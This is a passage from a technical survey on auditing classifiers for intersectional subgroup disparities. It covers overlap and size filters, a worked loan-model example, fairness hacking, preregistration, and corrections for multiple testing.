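A decision tree splits the data on one feature, splits each part again, and so on, so its subgroups share no members. Chung and colleagues included a tree in Slice Finder as an alternative search method. On the census data, it reported married people first, and "husband" and "wife" disappeared from the list. But the next four subgroups, all drawn from everyone else, had 7, 855, 5 and 101 members, and each needed at least four conditions to describe. In another experiment, Chung and colleagues planted errors in randomly chosen subgroups, some of which overlapped. The tree consistently located them less accurately than the search that allowed overlap.

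The main objection to a tree is that it puts each person in only one subgroup. In the hiring example, 60 applicants are both part-time and on temporary contracts, so they belong to two badly treated subgroups. If the tree splits on type of contract first, it divides the 200 part-time applicants into groups of 60 and 140, and "part-time" never appears as a single subgroup. If the minimum size were 150, both groups would be too small, and the audit would have no subgroup for part-time applicants. Greedy selection with an overlap limit close to zero has much the same effect, because keeping "female" rules out nearly every other subgroup that includes women.

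Allowing subgroups to overlap seems better than keeping them separate, since audits cross features largely because people belong to several groups at once. Separate subgroups do have advantages, though. Each person counts once, so the sizes add up to the total, and statistical tests are simpler when subgroups share no members.

### Showing the overlap

An auditor can also leave near-duplicates in the results and show how they overlap. Divisi, the tool by Sivaraman and colleagues, draws a map on which people with similar features appear close together, and marks the members of each selected subgroup in a different colour. A panel beside the map lists the size and outcome rate of every intersection.

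Sivaraman and colleagues watched 13 data scientists use the tool on airline passenger data. Nine used the map, six of them to discard subgroups that covered very similar passengers. One data scientist cut a list of five subgroups to three that captured the same population.

The display can also reveal subgroups that a filter would remove. Sivaraman and colleagues used Divisi to study prompts that had drawn one safe and one unsafe response from language models. These made up 15.9% of all prompts and 29% of those that asked for addresses. The map showed that the address prompts overlapped with prompts containing "try" or "trying", and the rate in the intersection was over 38%. A program with a containment limit would have dropped the intersection if it had already kept either of the larger subgroups. However, a map becomes hard to read with more than a few subgroups, and it leaves the selection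 to the auditor.

Near-duplicates can also be informative. In *Using Constraints to Discover Sparse and Alternative Subgroup Descriptions*, Bach (2024) searches for a second description that covers similar records with different features, to give the user several explanations to test.

The choice of which overlapping subgroup to keep matters especially for fairness. Suppose nearly all applicants under 25 are on temporary contracts, few older applicants are, and the classifier rejects most applicants in both groups. Ranking by size might keep "temporary contract" and drop "under 25", which would remove the protected attribute from the report. The classifier might be penalising either age or contract type, and the overlap filter doesn't show which. The auditor should therefore list close alternatives beside each subgroup the filter keeps.

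### Badly treated subgroups inside broader ones

The most serious drawback of limiting overlap is that the filter can drop a small subgroup that fares worse than the broad one containing it. In the earlier COMPAS example, the disparity in false positive rate was 59.4 points for men under 25 with more than three prior offences, and 52.7 points for men and women together. Keeping only the broader subgroup would understate the disparity for these men by nearly 7 points.

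The loss can be much larger. In *Looking for Trouble*, Pastor and colleagues created artificial data in which the disparity came from two subgroups, each defined by three conditions. With its default settings, Slice Finder returned six broader subgroups with two conditions each, so it never reached the real ones. It found them only when the researchers raised the minimum effect size.

A user study in the same paper suggests that this can mislead people. The researchers trained a model on COMPAS data after changing the outcome to "reoffended" for everyone over 45 charged with a misdemeanour. They asked 35 computer science students to find the subgroups most affected by the model's errors. Among the students who saw DivExplorer's results, 89% named either the exact subgroup or one of its two conditions. Most of those who saw Slice Finder's results named only one condition, because the program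 had reported each condition separately and stopped. The students were split into four groups, so each percentage is based on only about nine people.

A short calculation shows how much a filter can hide. When one subgroup lies inside another, their Jaccard overlap J equals the narrower one's share of the broader one, so:

disparity of broader subgroup = J × disparity of narrower subgroup + (1 − J) × disparity of everyone else in the broader subgroup

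For temporary workers and the women under 30 among them, this is 1/3 × (−35) + 2/3 × 2.5 = −10. Suppose the classifier accepts half of all applicants, the broader subgroup has a disparity of −10 points, and the filter drops a narrower one. If their overlap is 0.9, the narrower subgroup's disparity can be no worse than about −17 points, even if the classifier accepts everyone else in the broader subgroup. If their overlap is 0.5, the classifier could be rejecting everyone in the narrower subgroup.

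A high Jaccard limit, such as 0.9, is therefore fairly safe for nested subgroups, although it leaves more repetition in the list. A containment limit is not, because it can drop a narrower subgroup of any size. An auditor who wants a shorter list can still keep any nested subgroup that fares worse than the broader one by a set margin, such as 5 points. This requires looking at the classifier's decisions before the list is final, so the auditor should set the margin before looking.

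## What does the procedure find on a worked example?

Suppose a bank uses a model to predict which loan applicants will repay. An auditor has data on 10,000 past borrowers, including whether each one repaid, and can cross three features: sex, age band and type of contract. The numbers are invented.

| | Women, permanent | Women, temporary | Men, permanent | Men, temporary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
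| Under 30 | 600 | 900 | 900 | 600 | 3,000 |
| 30–59 | 2,000 | 400 | 2,000 | 400 | 4,800 |
| 60 and over | 900 | 200 | 1,000 | 100 | 2,200 |
| All ages | 3,500 | 1,500 | 3,900 | 1,100 | 10,000 |
| Wrong predictions | 290 | 210 | 450 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Error rate | 8.3% | 14.0% | 11.5% | 4.5% | 10.0% |

An audit by sex finds 500 errors among 5,000 women and 500 among 5,000 men. An audit by contract finds 740 errors among 7,400 permanent workers and 260 among 2,600 temporary ones. All four error rates are 10%, but the rate for women on temporary contracts is 14%.

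This is a milder version of the classifier that accepts only black men and white women. At an error rate of 10%, women on temporary contracts would have 150 errors, but they have 60 more than that. Men on permanent contracts also have 60 more than they would at that rate, and the other two groups each have 60 fewer. The exact balance is artificial, but Kearns and colleagues report that standard learning methods produced similar violations on real data.

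The table doesn't break down the errors by age, but its totals limit what the age pattern could be. Some of the results below depend on that pattern.

### Steps 1 and 2: listing the subgroups and removing small ones

The three features give 35 combinations: 7 with one feature, 16 with two and 12 with three. The auditor requires at least 5% of the data, or 500 people. That leaves 30 subgroups (7, 15 and 8) and removes these five:

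| Removed subgroup | People |
|---|---|
| 60 and over, temporary | 300 |
| Women, 30–59, temporary | 400 |
| Men, 30–59, temporary | 400 |
| Women, 60 and over, temporary | 200 |
| Men, 60 and over, temporary | 100 |

With support pruning, the program doesn't need to count the last two, because both lie inside the first.

A minimum subgroup size of 500 is reasonable for a disparity of this size. An error rate of 14% in a subgroup of 500 would be 3.0 standard errors above 10%, where a standard error is the typical size of the sampling error in a rate. In a subgroup of 100, the same rate would be only 1.3 standard errors above 10%, which could easily happen by chance.

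However, all five subgroups that the limit removes consist entirely of temporary workers. The four with three features contain 1,100 of the 2,600 temporary workers (42%).

The age band with the highest error rate could be among the removed subgroups. Pastor and colleagues point out that when an auditor splits a subgroup, some part has a disparity at least as large as the whole subgroup's, because the subgroup's disparity is a weighted average of its parts' disparities. So at least one age band of women on temporary contracts must have an error rate of 14% or more, and two of the three bands are below the size limit.

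In the most extreme case, the model could be wrong about all 200 women aged 60 and over on temporary contracts, with the other 10 errors among younger women. The audit wouldn't list that subgroup. It would still list the larger subgroup of all 1,100 women aged 60 and over, whose error rate would be at least 18%, so the auditor would have good reason to look further.

### Step 3: removing subgroups that overlap

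The auditor sets a maximum Jaccard overlap of 0.5. Consider just three of the 30 remaining subgroups:

| Pair | In both | In either | Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Women, temporary" (1,500) and "women, under 30, temporary" (900) | 900 | 1,500 | 0.60 |
| "Under 30, temporary" (1,500) and "women, under 30, temporary" (900) | 900 | 1,500 | 0.60 |
| "Women, temporary" (1,500) and "under 30, temporary" (1,500) | 900 | 2,100 | 0.43 |

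The auditor uses greedy selection. *What makes my queries slow?* (Remil, Bendimerad and colleagues, 2021) applies greedy selection to slow database queries. Its version removes a subgroup only if an overlap exceeds the limit, so an overlap of exactly 0.5 is allowed.

If the program takes the largest subgroup first, it can start with either of two that are tied at 1,500 people. In both cases it keeps the other (overlap 0.43) and drops "women, under 30, temporary" (overlap 0.60). If it starts with that 900-person subgroup instead, it drops both of the larger ones, and the report no longer shows the disparity for women on temporary contracts as a whole.

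An auditor might start with the smaller subgroup because of its error rate. Many programs rank by a score of this form, which Remil and colleagues give:

score = (share of records)^a × disparity

The exponent a, between 0 and 1, sets how much size counts. The 900 younger women could have anywhere from 0 to 210 errors, and would have 126 if errors were spread evenly across ages. The table shows how many errors would rank them first of the three.

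| a | What the score represents | Errors needed among the 900 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Disparity alone | 127 |
| 0.5 | The same ordering as a binomial test | 137 |
| 1 | Disparity multiplied by population share | 151 |

With a = 0, the program reports only "women, under 30, temporary" when there are 127 errors, but only the other two subgroups when there are 125. A difference of two predictions in 10,000 therefore changes the whole list. *Anytime Discovery of a Diverse Set of Patterns* (2016) filters in the same way, starting from the highest-quality pattern, so it should also be sensitive to small differences.

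Remil and colleagues offer hierarchical clustering as an alternative to setting an overlap limit. The program repeatedly merges the most similar subgroups, and the user chooses how many clusters to end up with. This doesn't determine where the 900 younger women belong, because they are equally similar to both larger subgroups. If the user asks for two clusters, the program could merge them with either.

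### Running the filter on all 30 subgroups

The result is worse when the program filters the full list, starting with the largest subgroup. It reaches "temporary" (2,600 people) before "women, temporary". Their overlap is 1,500 / 2,600 = 0.58, so the program drops "women, temporary". It keeps "men, temporary" because that subgroup's overlap with "temporary" is only 0.42.

Seventeen subgroups survive. They include temporary workers, with an error rate of 10%, and men on temporary contracts, with a rate of 4.5%, but not women on temporary contracts, whose rate is 14%. A careful reader could work out the women's rate by subtraction, but an audit shouldn't rely on that. The omission illustrates Remil and colleagues' warning that a low limit can remove interesting subgroups.

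The list also depends on how the program treats an overlap of exactly 0.5. Seven of the 17 groups it keeps have that overlap with a broader group. If the rule required overlaps to be below 0.5, the program would drop those seven and keep six others instead, including "women, under 30, temporary".

One solution is to keep all seven single-feature groups and compare crossed subgroups only with one another. The program then keeps "Women, temporary" when it takes the largest subgroups first. This seems sensible for a fairness audit, because most readers will want to see the single-feature results anyway.

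Comparing each subgroup's disparity with those of its broader versions can also work, but the result depends on the margin. Women on temporary contracts have a disparity of 4 points, while women overall and temporary workers overall each have a disparity of 0. The 5-point margin that Pastor and colleagues used on census data would drop this subgroup but keep men on temporary contracts, whose disparity is −5.5 points. The 1-point margin in DivExplorer's example code would keep both.

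### Step 4: measuring the disparity

The standard error for 1,500 people at a true rate of 10% is

√(0.10 × 0.90 / 1,500) = 0.0077, or 0.77 percentage points

The observed rate is 4 points above 10%, or 4 / 0.77 = 5.2 standard errors. A gap this large would occur by chance in less than one in a million samples, so it would remain significant even after a strict correction for testing 30 subgroups.

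The exact distance depends on the reference value and the test:

| Method | Gap (points) | Standard error (points) | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against a fixed rate of 10% | 4.0 | 0.77 | 5.2 |
| Against everyone else | 4.7 | 0.95 | 5.0 |
| DivExplorer's test | 4.0 | 0.95 | 4.3 |

The second method compares the subgroup with the other 8,500 people, who have 790 errors, a rate of 9.3%. Ferrara and colleagues use this comparison in their test, but say that using the whole population instead usually makes little difference, especially for small subgroups. Here the subgroup is 15% of the population, so its errors raise the overall rate and make the gap look smaller.

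DivExplorer's test adjusts both rates with the (K + 1) / (N + 2) formula described earlier, then divides the gap between them by their combined uncertainty. All three methods lead to the same conclusion.

The other combinations of sex and contract also differ clearly from the fixed average rate of 10%. Women on permanent contracts are 3.4 standard errors below it, men on permanent contracts are 3.2 above, and men on temporary contracts are 6.0 below. The strongest statistical evidence is therefore for men on temporary contracts, who have the fewest errors, although the group an auditor should worry about is women on temporary contracts.

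Multiplying by population share makes all four disparities the same size. Each group has 60 errors too many or too few, and dividing by the total population of 10,000 gives a weighted disparity of 0.6 points. An auditor who used only this measure couldn't tell that the model is worse for women on temporary contracts than for men on permanent ones.

### Changing one setting at a time

*Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD* offers a simple model for checking the settings. *Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD* (2026) studies how well software extracts information from legal contracts. It set a minimum of 30 contracts per subgroup in advance, later tried 20 and 40, and kept the original result as the main one. Doing the same with the loan audit gives:

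| Setting changed | Subgroups large enough | Kept from the three, largest first | Kept from the three, 900-person subgroup first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (5% and 0.5) | 30 | "Women, temporary"; "under 30, temporary" | "Women, under 30, temporary" |
| Size limit of 2% | 34 | No change | No change |
| Size limit of 10% | 24 | No change | "Women, temporary"; "under 30, temporary" |
| Overlap limit of 0.7 | 30 | All three | All three |

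With a 2% limit, only men aged 60 and over on temporary contracts are too few to include. Women of that age on temporary contracts number exactly 200, so they stay only if the rule is "at least 2%" rather than "more than 2%". Pastor and colleagues describe their limit as "above" the threshold in the text and "at least" the threshold in the pseudocode. Either way, the extra subgroups add little evidence, because an error rate of 14% among 200 people would be 1.9 standard errors above the average.

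A 10% limit removes the 900 younger women, so the order no longer matters for the other two subgroups. It also removes every three-feature subgroup of temporary workers, so the audit can't show which women on temporary contracts have the most errors.

Raising the minimum subgroup size to 20% would make the audit misleading. Of the four combinations of sex and contract, the two with temporary contracts would be too small to include. Only women and men on permanent contracts would remain, and of these the men have the higher error rate. The audit would miss the 14% error rate for women on temporary contracts and make the model look unfair to men.

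Changing the overlap limit has a larger effect than moving the size limit between 2% and 10%. With an overlap limit of 0.7, the program keeps "women, temporary" whatever order it considers the subgroups in, because that subgroup's largest overlap with any other is 0.60. On the full list, the program keeps 23 of the 30 subgroups when it takes the largest first. The report is more repetitive as a result, since it includes all three of the subgroups considered above.

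A limit that works on one dataset may remove almost nothing from another. *Scalable Statistical Root Cause Analysis on App Telemetry* (2020) describes a tool that groups similar explanations for software bugs and keeps the best from each group. Engineers usually set its similarity limit at 0.9, which removes 85–90% of the explanations. In the loan audit, the same limit would remove only one of the 30 subgroups, men aged 60 and over on permanent contracts, who make up 91% of all men in that age band.

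Changing one setting at a time can miss interactions between settings, so *One Model Many Scores* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2023) runs every combination of the choices under study, an approach called multiverse analysis. Here, three size limits (2%, 5% and 10%), two overlap limits (0.5 and 0.7) and two orders give 12 combinations. With only the three subgroups, "women, temporary" survives in 10 of them. It is dropped when the 900-person subgroup comes first, the overlap limit is 0.5 and the size limit is 2% or 5%. On the full list, with the largest subgroups taken first, it survives at all three size limits when the overlap limit is 0.7 and at none of them when it is 0.5.

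## Do fixed selection rules prevent cherry-picking?

In the loan audit, the overlap limit alone could determine whether the report showed the 14% error rate for women on temporary contracts. An auditor might choose that limit innocently, or because of how it changes which results are reported. Choosing which subgroups to report because of their results is cherry-picking. A model's owner may report only the groups on which the model looks fair, while a critic may report only the group on which it looks worst.

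The owner of the loan model could publish four error rates of exactly 10%, for women, men, permanent workers and temporary workers. A critic could publish only the 14% rate, and all five numbers would be correct. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a review of algorithm audits, warns that auditors "can almost always find some metric that suggests inequity".

### Fairness hacking

*Fairness Hacking* (Meding and Hagendorff, 2023) gives an early systematic account of the problem. It compares the problem with p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. Unlike p-hacking, cherry-picking in a fairness audit can aim for either result, because a company usually hopes to find no significant disparity and a critic hopes to find one.

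They call it "intra-metric" hacking when an auditor keeps one metric and adds or removes attributes until the result is convenient, and "inter-metric" hacking when the auditor keeps the groups and tries different metrics.

One demonstration of intra-metric hacking used 100 invented people with 1,000 random yes-or-no attributes each, and an algorithm that was equally accurate for everyone. Some attributes still showed large gaps by chance. Two people who had agreed on a metric could each find an attribute on which the algorithm seemed biased against them, and an outsider could point to an attribute with no gap.

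They then used real data from an American survey of medical spending, with a model that predicts how much health care people use and 134 yes-or-no attributes. The gap by race was 8.4 percentage points in selection rate, 6.4 in error rate and 12.1 in the share of true cases that the model identified. All three gaps were significant when race was the only attribute tested, but only the gap in selection rate remained significant after a strict correction for testing 134 attributes. A critic who searched all 134 and presented race as the only test would overstate the evidence. An owner could make a gap look insignificant by testing race alongside 133 attributes that nobody had asked about.

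Changing the metric could reverse the direction of the bias. Of 12 metrics, eight indicated bias against black people and four against white people.

In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica and the software developer Northpointe had a similar disagreement over how to measure the fairness of COMPAS, Northpointe's tool for scoring defendants' risk of reoffending. ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black people were more likely than white people to have received medium or high risk scores. Northpointe replied that black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate. COMPAS couldn't satisfy both standards because the overall reoffending rates of the two groups differed. Meding and Hagendorff don't accuse either side of fairness hacking.

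### What a fixed rule achieves

When a program selects the subgroups by a fixed rule, anyone with the same data and settings gets the same list. If the ranking doesn't depend on the classifier's decisions, the rule also can't leave out a subgroup because of its result. The classifier's owner and its critics then both have to report all the results on the list, good and bad.

"The same settings" has to include everything that affects the output. A program that samples people at random, as Divisi does, needs a recorded random seed. If the list of subgroups depends on the classifier's decisions, even differences in how computers do arithmetic can change it.

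Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, tested this by changing only the arithmetic and keeping the models, records, thresholds and audit code fixed. Switching to a less precise number format changed 41 of a small language model's 204,204 decisions on one graphics processor and 39 on another. The two sets of people affected had a Jaccard overlap of only 0.38. The arithmetic changes altered no verdicts in the tests planned in advance, except in tests that used survey weights.

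Larger changes in how the model ran altered some verdicts. When a bigger language model ran with 8-bit numbers, it selected 54% of people instead of 45%, and the gap in selection rate between the sexes fell from 5.67 to 4.17 percentage points. The model then passed a 5-point tolerance, but it failed again when Zhang and Chu held the number of people selected constant. An owner could choose a configuration because it passes, so the audit should record which configuration was used.

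### The choices that remain

A fixed rule replaces the choice of subgroups with a choice of settings. Each of these settings can change what a reader sees:

| Choice | How it could change the report |
|---|---|
| Features to cross | Without type of contract, the loan audit cannot list women on temporary contracts |
| Bin boundaries | A wider age band can dilute a disparity among the youngest people |
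| Merged categories | A badly treated nationality can disappear into a category with a well-treated one |
| Number of features combined | A cap of one leaves error rates of 10% for both sexes and both contract types |
| Minimum size | Any limit above 15% of the data removes women on temporary contracts |
| Overlap limit | With the largest subgroups first, a limit of 0.5 removes them too |
| Ranking order | Starting with a narrow subgroup can remove a broader one |
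| Metric | False positives and false negatives can point in opposite directions |
| Reference group | The women's disparity is 4 points against everyone, 2.5 against men on permanent contracts and 9.5 against men on temporary contracts |

With just two reasonable options for each choice, an auditor has 2^9 = 512 possible audits, all of which follow a fixed rule.

Simson and colleagues measured how much such choices can matter. They trained 61,440 models to predict who has public health insurance, then evaluated each model in 28 ways without changing it. They compared racial groups separately or merged all minorities into one group, kept or excluded the groups the developer had dropped from the training data, and used either the full test data or one of six subsets, such as Los Angeles or citizens only. The fairness score was the larger of the gaps between groups in true positive and false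 positive rates, so 0 was the best possible score and 1 the worst.

For 94.5% of the models, the best and worst scores differed by at least 0.9. One model scored 0.638 in the standard evaluation and a perfect 0 in another. Tiny groups probably account for much of this spread, since the score uses the largest gap between any two groups and the two smallest racial groups made up 0.33% of the data. A minimum group size would reduce that noise, but excluding groups was one of the ways to improve the score.

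The table of choices omits the statistical formula. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, tested whether 34 car insurers in Illinois used an area's risk level as a stand-in for race. The usual formula flagged none of them. A corrected formula found a significant effect for all 34, and 16 also exceeded a 10% threshold for practical importance. Huang and Hooker argue that the usual formula is wrong for prices set by an algorithm, but an auditor who hadn't named a formula in advance could use whichever gave the preferred answer.

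Honest analysts struggle with these choices too. Four of the 13 data scientists who tried Divisi found subgroups defined by a "neutral" rating unhelpful, and wanted to exclude that value or merge it with another. Others wanted to remove features they suspected of producing spurious patterns, but without letting their own biases affect the choice. In an earlier interview, an expert described a study of disparities in medical records, where the team had thousands of diagnosis codes to choose from. The team kept the codes that earlier research had linked to disparities. This is a sensible way to shorten a list, but it partly selects features by their expected results. Sivaraman and colleagues acknowledge that defining the space of possible subgroups remains a limitation of the tool.

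### Ranking by size or by disparity

Ranking subgroups by size doesn't use the classifier's decisions, so an owner can't change the list by retraining the model, and auditors can compare two versions on the same subgroups. This holds as long as the minimum size doesn't depend on the decisions either.

When the program ranks subgroups by disparity, each result affects which other subgroups pass the overlap filter, so two errors could change the whole list in the loan audit. The program also always starts with the worst results, much as a critic would, but the ranking rule is stated openly and applied to every model.

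Ranking by disparity can also help an owner, because a small subgroup that displaces larger ones makes the problem seem to affect fewer people. Ranking by size therefore seems better for an audit meant to resist cherry-picking, but it doesn't protect against an auditor who has already seen the disparities and chooses the other settings based on them.

### Publishing the settings before seeing the results

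Meding and Hagendorff recommend choosing the attributes and metric in advance and, in the longer term, registering the whole plan. Huang and Hooker set out eight decisions that an auditor must make before examining the data, from the fairness criterion to the sample. The result of their test is a pass, a fail or "insufficient information", and a pass requires evidence that the disparity is within the tolerance. An owner therefore can't get a pass by using groups too small to test.

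Alseelawi and Aljumaily (2026), in *Qistas*, have preregistered a planned study of how language models treat Iraq's regional and religious communities. They have published four hypotheses, the tests and the exclusion rules, and promise to record any later changes publicly. They will report results for a single subject area only descriptively, and their software will mark any slice with fewer than 25 matched pairs of prompts as insufficient. They know of no earlier fairness benchmark for language models that published its hypotheses in advance.

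The researchers haven't yet evaluated any models, so the plan is untested. It has already helped, though, because when a review found faults in 24 of 25 draft groups of test items, they could correct the faults without knowing how the corrections would affect the results.

An auditor who ranks subgroups by size can check the settings in the same way. In the loan audit, they could generate the list, notice that women on temporary contracts were missing, and raise the overlap limit before seeing any predictions.

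The main weakness of advance publication is that an owner can run all 512 audits privately and then "register" the most flattering one. This is possible because a model's owner usually has the data already, whereas researchers can register a plan for an experiment before its data exist. Using records collected after publication, such as next quarter's applicants, would make this harder, although a disparity the owner has already found would probably persist.

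The model's owner can also use published settings to work out which subgroups to improve before the audit. Alseelawi and Aljumaily will keep at least half of their test items secret. An auditor could similarly keep the settings secret by giving them to a third party to hold until the model is final.

### Showing results over a grid of settings

Simson and colleagues recommend reporting every result of a multiverse analysis, such as the grid of 12 combinations in the loan audit. For a finished model, this takes little work because the auditor only has to repeat the evaluation. A disparity that appears under nearly all settings is hard to dismiss as the product of one convenient choice.

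A grid can mislead if the auditor reports only a summary. When the program filters all 30 subgroups in the loan audit from largest to smallest, it keeps women on temporary contracts at overlap limits of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.7, but drops them at 0.4 and 0.5. At 0.3, it drops the broader subgroup "temporary contract" because it overlaps too much with "under 30", so that subgroup can no longer exclude women on temporary contracts.

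An owner and a critic could therefore report different results from grids that both look reasonable. The owner could test limits of 0.40, 0.45, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60 and report that the subgroup appeared under only one setting in five, while the critic could test 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 and report four in five.

Simson and colleagues warn against searching a grid for the best score, and say that no list of choices can be complete. The auditor should fix the grid in advance and publish every result, including the worst. Zhang and Chu propose something similar for numerical settings, reporting each verdict's range separately from its sampling uncertainty. A grid can't include a feature that nobody recorded, but it makes a disparity much less likely to stay hidden because of one number.

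### Releasing the full list of candidates

The auditor can also publish the unfiltered list of subgroups, with the size and metric value of each. For the loan audit this is a table of 35 rows, and for larger audits it can be a downloadable file. Readers can then apply their own limits, so an owner gains little by tuning the size or overlap filter.

The full list also gives critics more results to pick from, but other readers can see how many subgroups a critic passed over and allow for that when they judge the evidence. Privacy is a more serious problem, because the results for a very small subgroup may reveal information about identifiable people. The auditor may have to withhold the rates for these subgroups and publish only their definitions.

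Meding and Hagendorff are wary of reporting every metric because metrics can contradict one another. They would rather have the auditor justify a choice of metric, though they accept that reporting them all can expose hidden moral assumptions. Their objection doesn't apply to subgroups, since error rates of 14% for one group and 4.5% for another don't contradict each other. Releasing the list seems the most effective remedy for misuse of the two filters, but it doesn't address the choice of features, bins and merged categories that produced the candidates.

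### Letting someone else choose the settings

Those earlier choices are the best reason to involve someone other than the model's owner. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in their opinion piece *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, argue that an audit should identify who defined the problem, who controls the system, who benefits, who bears the errors and who can contest its decisions. They don't discuss subgroup settings, but their argument extends to them.

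Their main example is an American algorithm that chose patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs. Hospitals had spent less on black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses, so black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. An audit that used recorded costs as the correct answer could have found equal error rates in every subgroup. Replacing cost with a closer measure of need would have raised the share of selected patients who were black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

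An outside auditor has less reason than the owner to flatter the model, but may depend on the owner for data or future work. A critic has an interest in finding problems. A regulator could require the same settings across a whole industry, which would stop owners from tailoring them, although a minimum subgroup size that suits a large bank may exclude most subgroups at a small one. The owner and a critic could also agree on the settings before either sees the results. They would have to agree on the groups as well as the metric, since the two people in Meding and Hagendorff's simulation agreed on a metric and could still each claim bias.

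### Separating exploratory from confirmatory audits

An exploratory audit looks for possible problems, and a confirmatory audit tests for specific ones. *Beyond Protected Attributes*, a comparison of methods for finding unusual subgroups, calls for a balance between the two. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest stating which kind of analysis is being done and limiting what analysts can do in each.

In an exploratory audit, the auditor can change bins, try several metrics and follow up anything odd. The result is a question, such as whether the model makes more errors for women on temporary contracts. A confirmatory audit then tries to answer that question using fresh data and fixed settings. A critic can search for the worst subgroup as long as they report the search as exploratory. The model's owner can't present an exploratory audit that found nothing as proof of fairness.

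An audit of crossed subgroups should explore them before running a main test. Huang and Hooker examine separate risk levels and areas only after a model has failed the main test. This order is reasonable for explaining a known disparity, but it would miss the problem in the loan audit. The model there has equal error rates for women and men, so it would pass a test by sex, and nobody would look at type of contract.

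Labels help when one report contains both planned and unplanned analyses. Zhang and Chu label each of their analyses as specified before any run, planned before a later stage, or added after seeing the results. Readers still have to trust the labels unless the auditor published the plan with a date.

### How much discretion do the size and overlap limits remove?

An auditor who can report any selection of the loan audit's 35 subgroups has 2^35, or about 34 billion, possible reports. A fixed rule with 512 combinations of settings allows at most 512 reports, but an owner who wants to hide one subgroup needs only one combination that leaves it out.

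Neither limit was designed mainly to prevent cherry-picking. The minimum size restrains critics more than owners because it removes the tiny subgroups with the most extreme rates. Owners can also use it to exclude an inconvenient group, but to hide women on temporary contracts, the owner would have to defend a minimum above 15% of the data, which most readers would probably question.

The overlap limit stops a critic from counting one disparity many times, and an owner from filling a report with near-copies of one well-treated group. But it seems easier to abuse than the minimum size, because its effects are harder to predict. When the largest subgroups are considered first, any limit from about 0.37 to 0.57 leaves out women on temporary contracts, and a reader would have no particular reason to question a limit of 0.5.

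## How can an audit tell a real disparity from a chance one?

Fixed rules limit an auditor's freedom to pick convenient results, but chance can still produce false ones. A statistical test usually flags a disparity when its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is the probability that sampling error alone would produce a disparity at least this large. Each test of a fairly treated subgroup therefore has about a 5% chance of a false alarm, and these chances accumulate. Chung and colleagues give the figure for eight independent tests, which have a 34% chance of at least one false alarm:

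1 − 0.95^8 = 0.34

If the loan audit's 30 tests, one for each subgroup that met the minimum size, were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 79%, and there would be 1.5 false alarms on average. Overlapping subgroups share people, so their false alarms tend to occur together. This lowers the chance of having any, but the average stays at 1.5, so an audit with one false alarm is more likely to have several. A reader could easily think that they confirm each other.

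### The largest disparity is usually an overestimate

Suppose an audit covers 30 separate subgroups of 500 people each, and the true error rate is 10% in all of them. The highest observed rate will be nearly 13% on average. Selection also inflates estimates of real disparities, because a subgroup is more likely to top the list if chance has exaggerated its disparity. This selection effect occurs whenever an auditor uses the same data to find a disparity and to measure it.

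In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) studied a language model's answers to questions about long documents. They tested 34 properties of the questions on half of the data. In that half, questions with many names and similar phrases had an error rate 36 percentage points lower than the others, but in the other half the difference was only 5 points. Selection also seems to have inflated patterns that held up. In another of their experiments, the average difference for six such patterns fell from 46 points to 34.

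A minimum subgroup size reduces the selection effect but doesn't remove it. With 2,000 people per subgroup instead of 500, the highest of the 30 observed rates would average about 11.4%. The expected number of false alarms wouldn't change, because a 5% test has the same chance of a false alarm at either size.

An overlap limit reduces the number of tests. In the loan audit, one version of the filter kept 17 of the 30 subgroups, which would still allow up to a 58% chance of a false alarm. If the filter ranks subgroups by size, the auditor only has to correct for those 17. If it ranks them by disparity, it keeps the most extreme member of each overlapping cluster, which worsens the selection effect, so the auditor has to correct for all 30.

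### Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% among the tests. With 30 tests, a subgroup needs a p-value below 0.05 / 30 = 0.0017, so its disparity has to be at least about 3.1 standard errors from zero instead of 2. The chance of any false alarm in the audit is then at most 5%. This holds however much the subgroups overlap, because the probability that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their probabilities. The correction assumes only that each p-value is valid by itself. In the loan audit, men on permanent contracts narrowly pass, at 3.2 standard errors.

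The Bonferroni correction makes the audit miss more real disparities. To keep an 80% chance of detecting a given disparity, each subgroup needs about twice as many people for 30 tests as for one, and about six times as many for the 56 million combinations in the twelve-feature census dataset. The correction also treats near-duplicate subgroups as separate tests, so 50 copies of one subgroup count as 50 tests.

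The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flagged subgroups that aren't real violations. The auditor sorts the p-values of all m subgroups from smallest to largest and compares the k-th with k × q / m, where q is the highest acceptable false discovery rate. The procedure flags every subgroup up to the last one that meets its limit. This invented example has ten subgroups, with both corrections set at 10%:

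| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.033 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.038 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.070 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 6–10 | 0.20 or more | 0.01 | 0.06–0.10 |

Bonferroni flags one subgroup and Benjamini–Hochberg flags four. The third-smallest p-value exceeds its limit, but Benjamini–Hochberg still flags that subgroup because the fourth-smallest meets its limit.

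The 36-point difference in the language model's errors would not have counted as significant under the procedure. Its p-value was 0.008, which looks convincing for a single test, but the smallest of 34 p-values has to be at or below 0.10 / 34 = 0.003.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure requires p-values that are independent or that rise and fall together in a certain way. It also limits only the expected share of false alarms among all the subgroups it flags, and Repantis and colleagues warn that this guarantee may not hold if those subgroups are filtered further. Suppose it flags 18 near-duplicates with the same real disparity and two false alarms, so that one flag in ten is false. An overlap filter could then leave one near-duplicate and both false alarms, making two flags in three false. It therefore seems better to filter by size and overlap first, without looking at the disparities, and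 then test what remains.

### Spending a budget of false alarms

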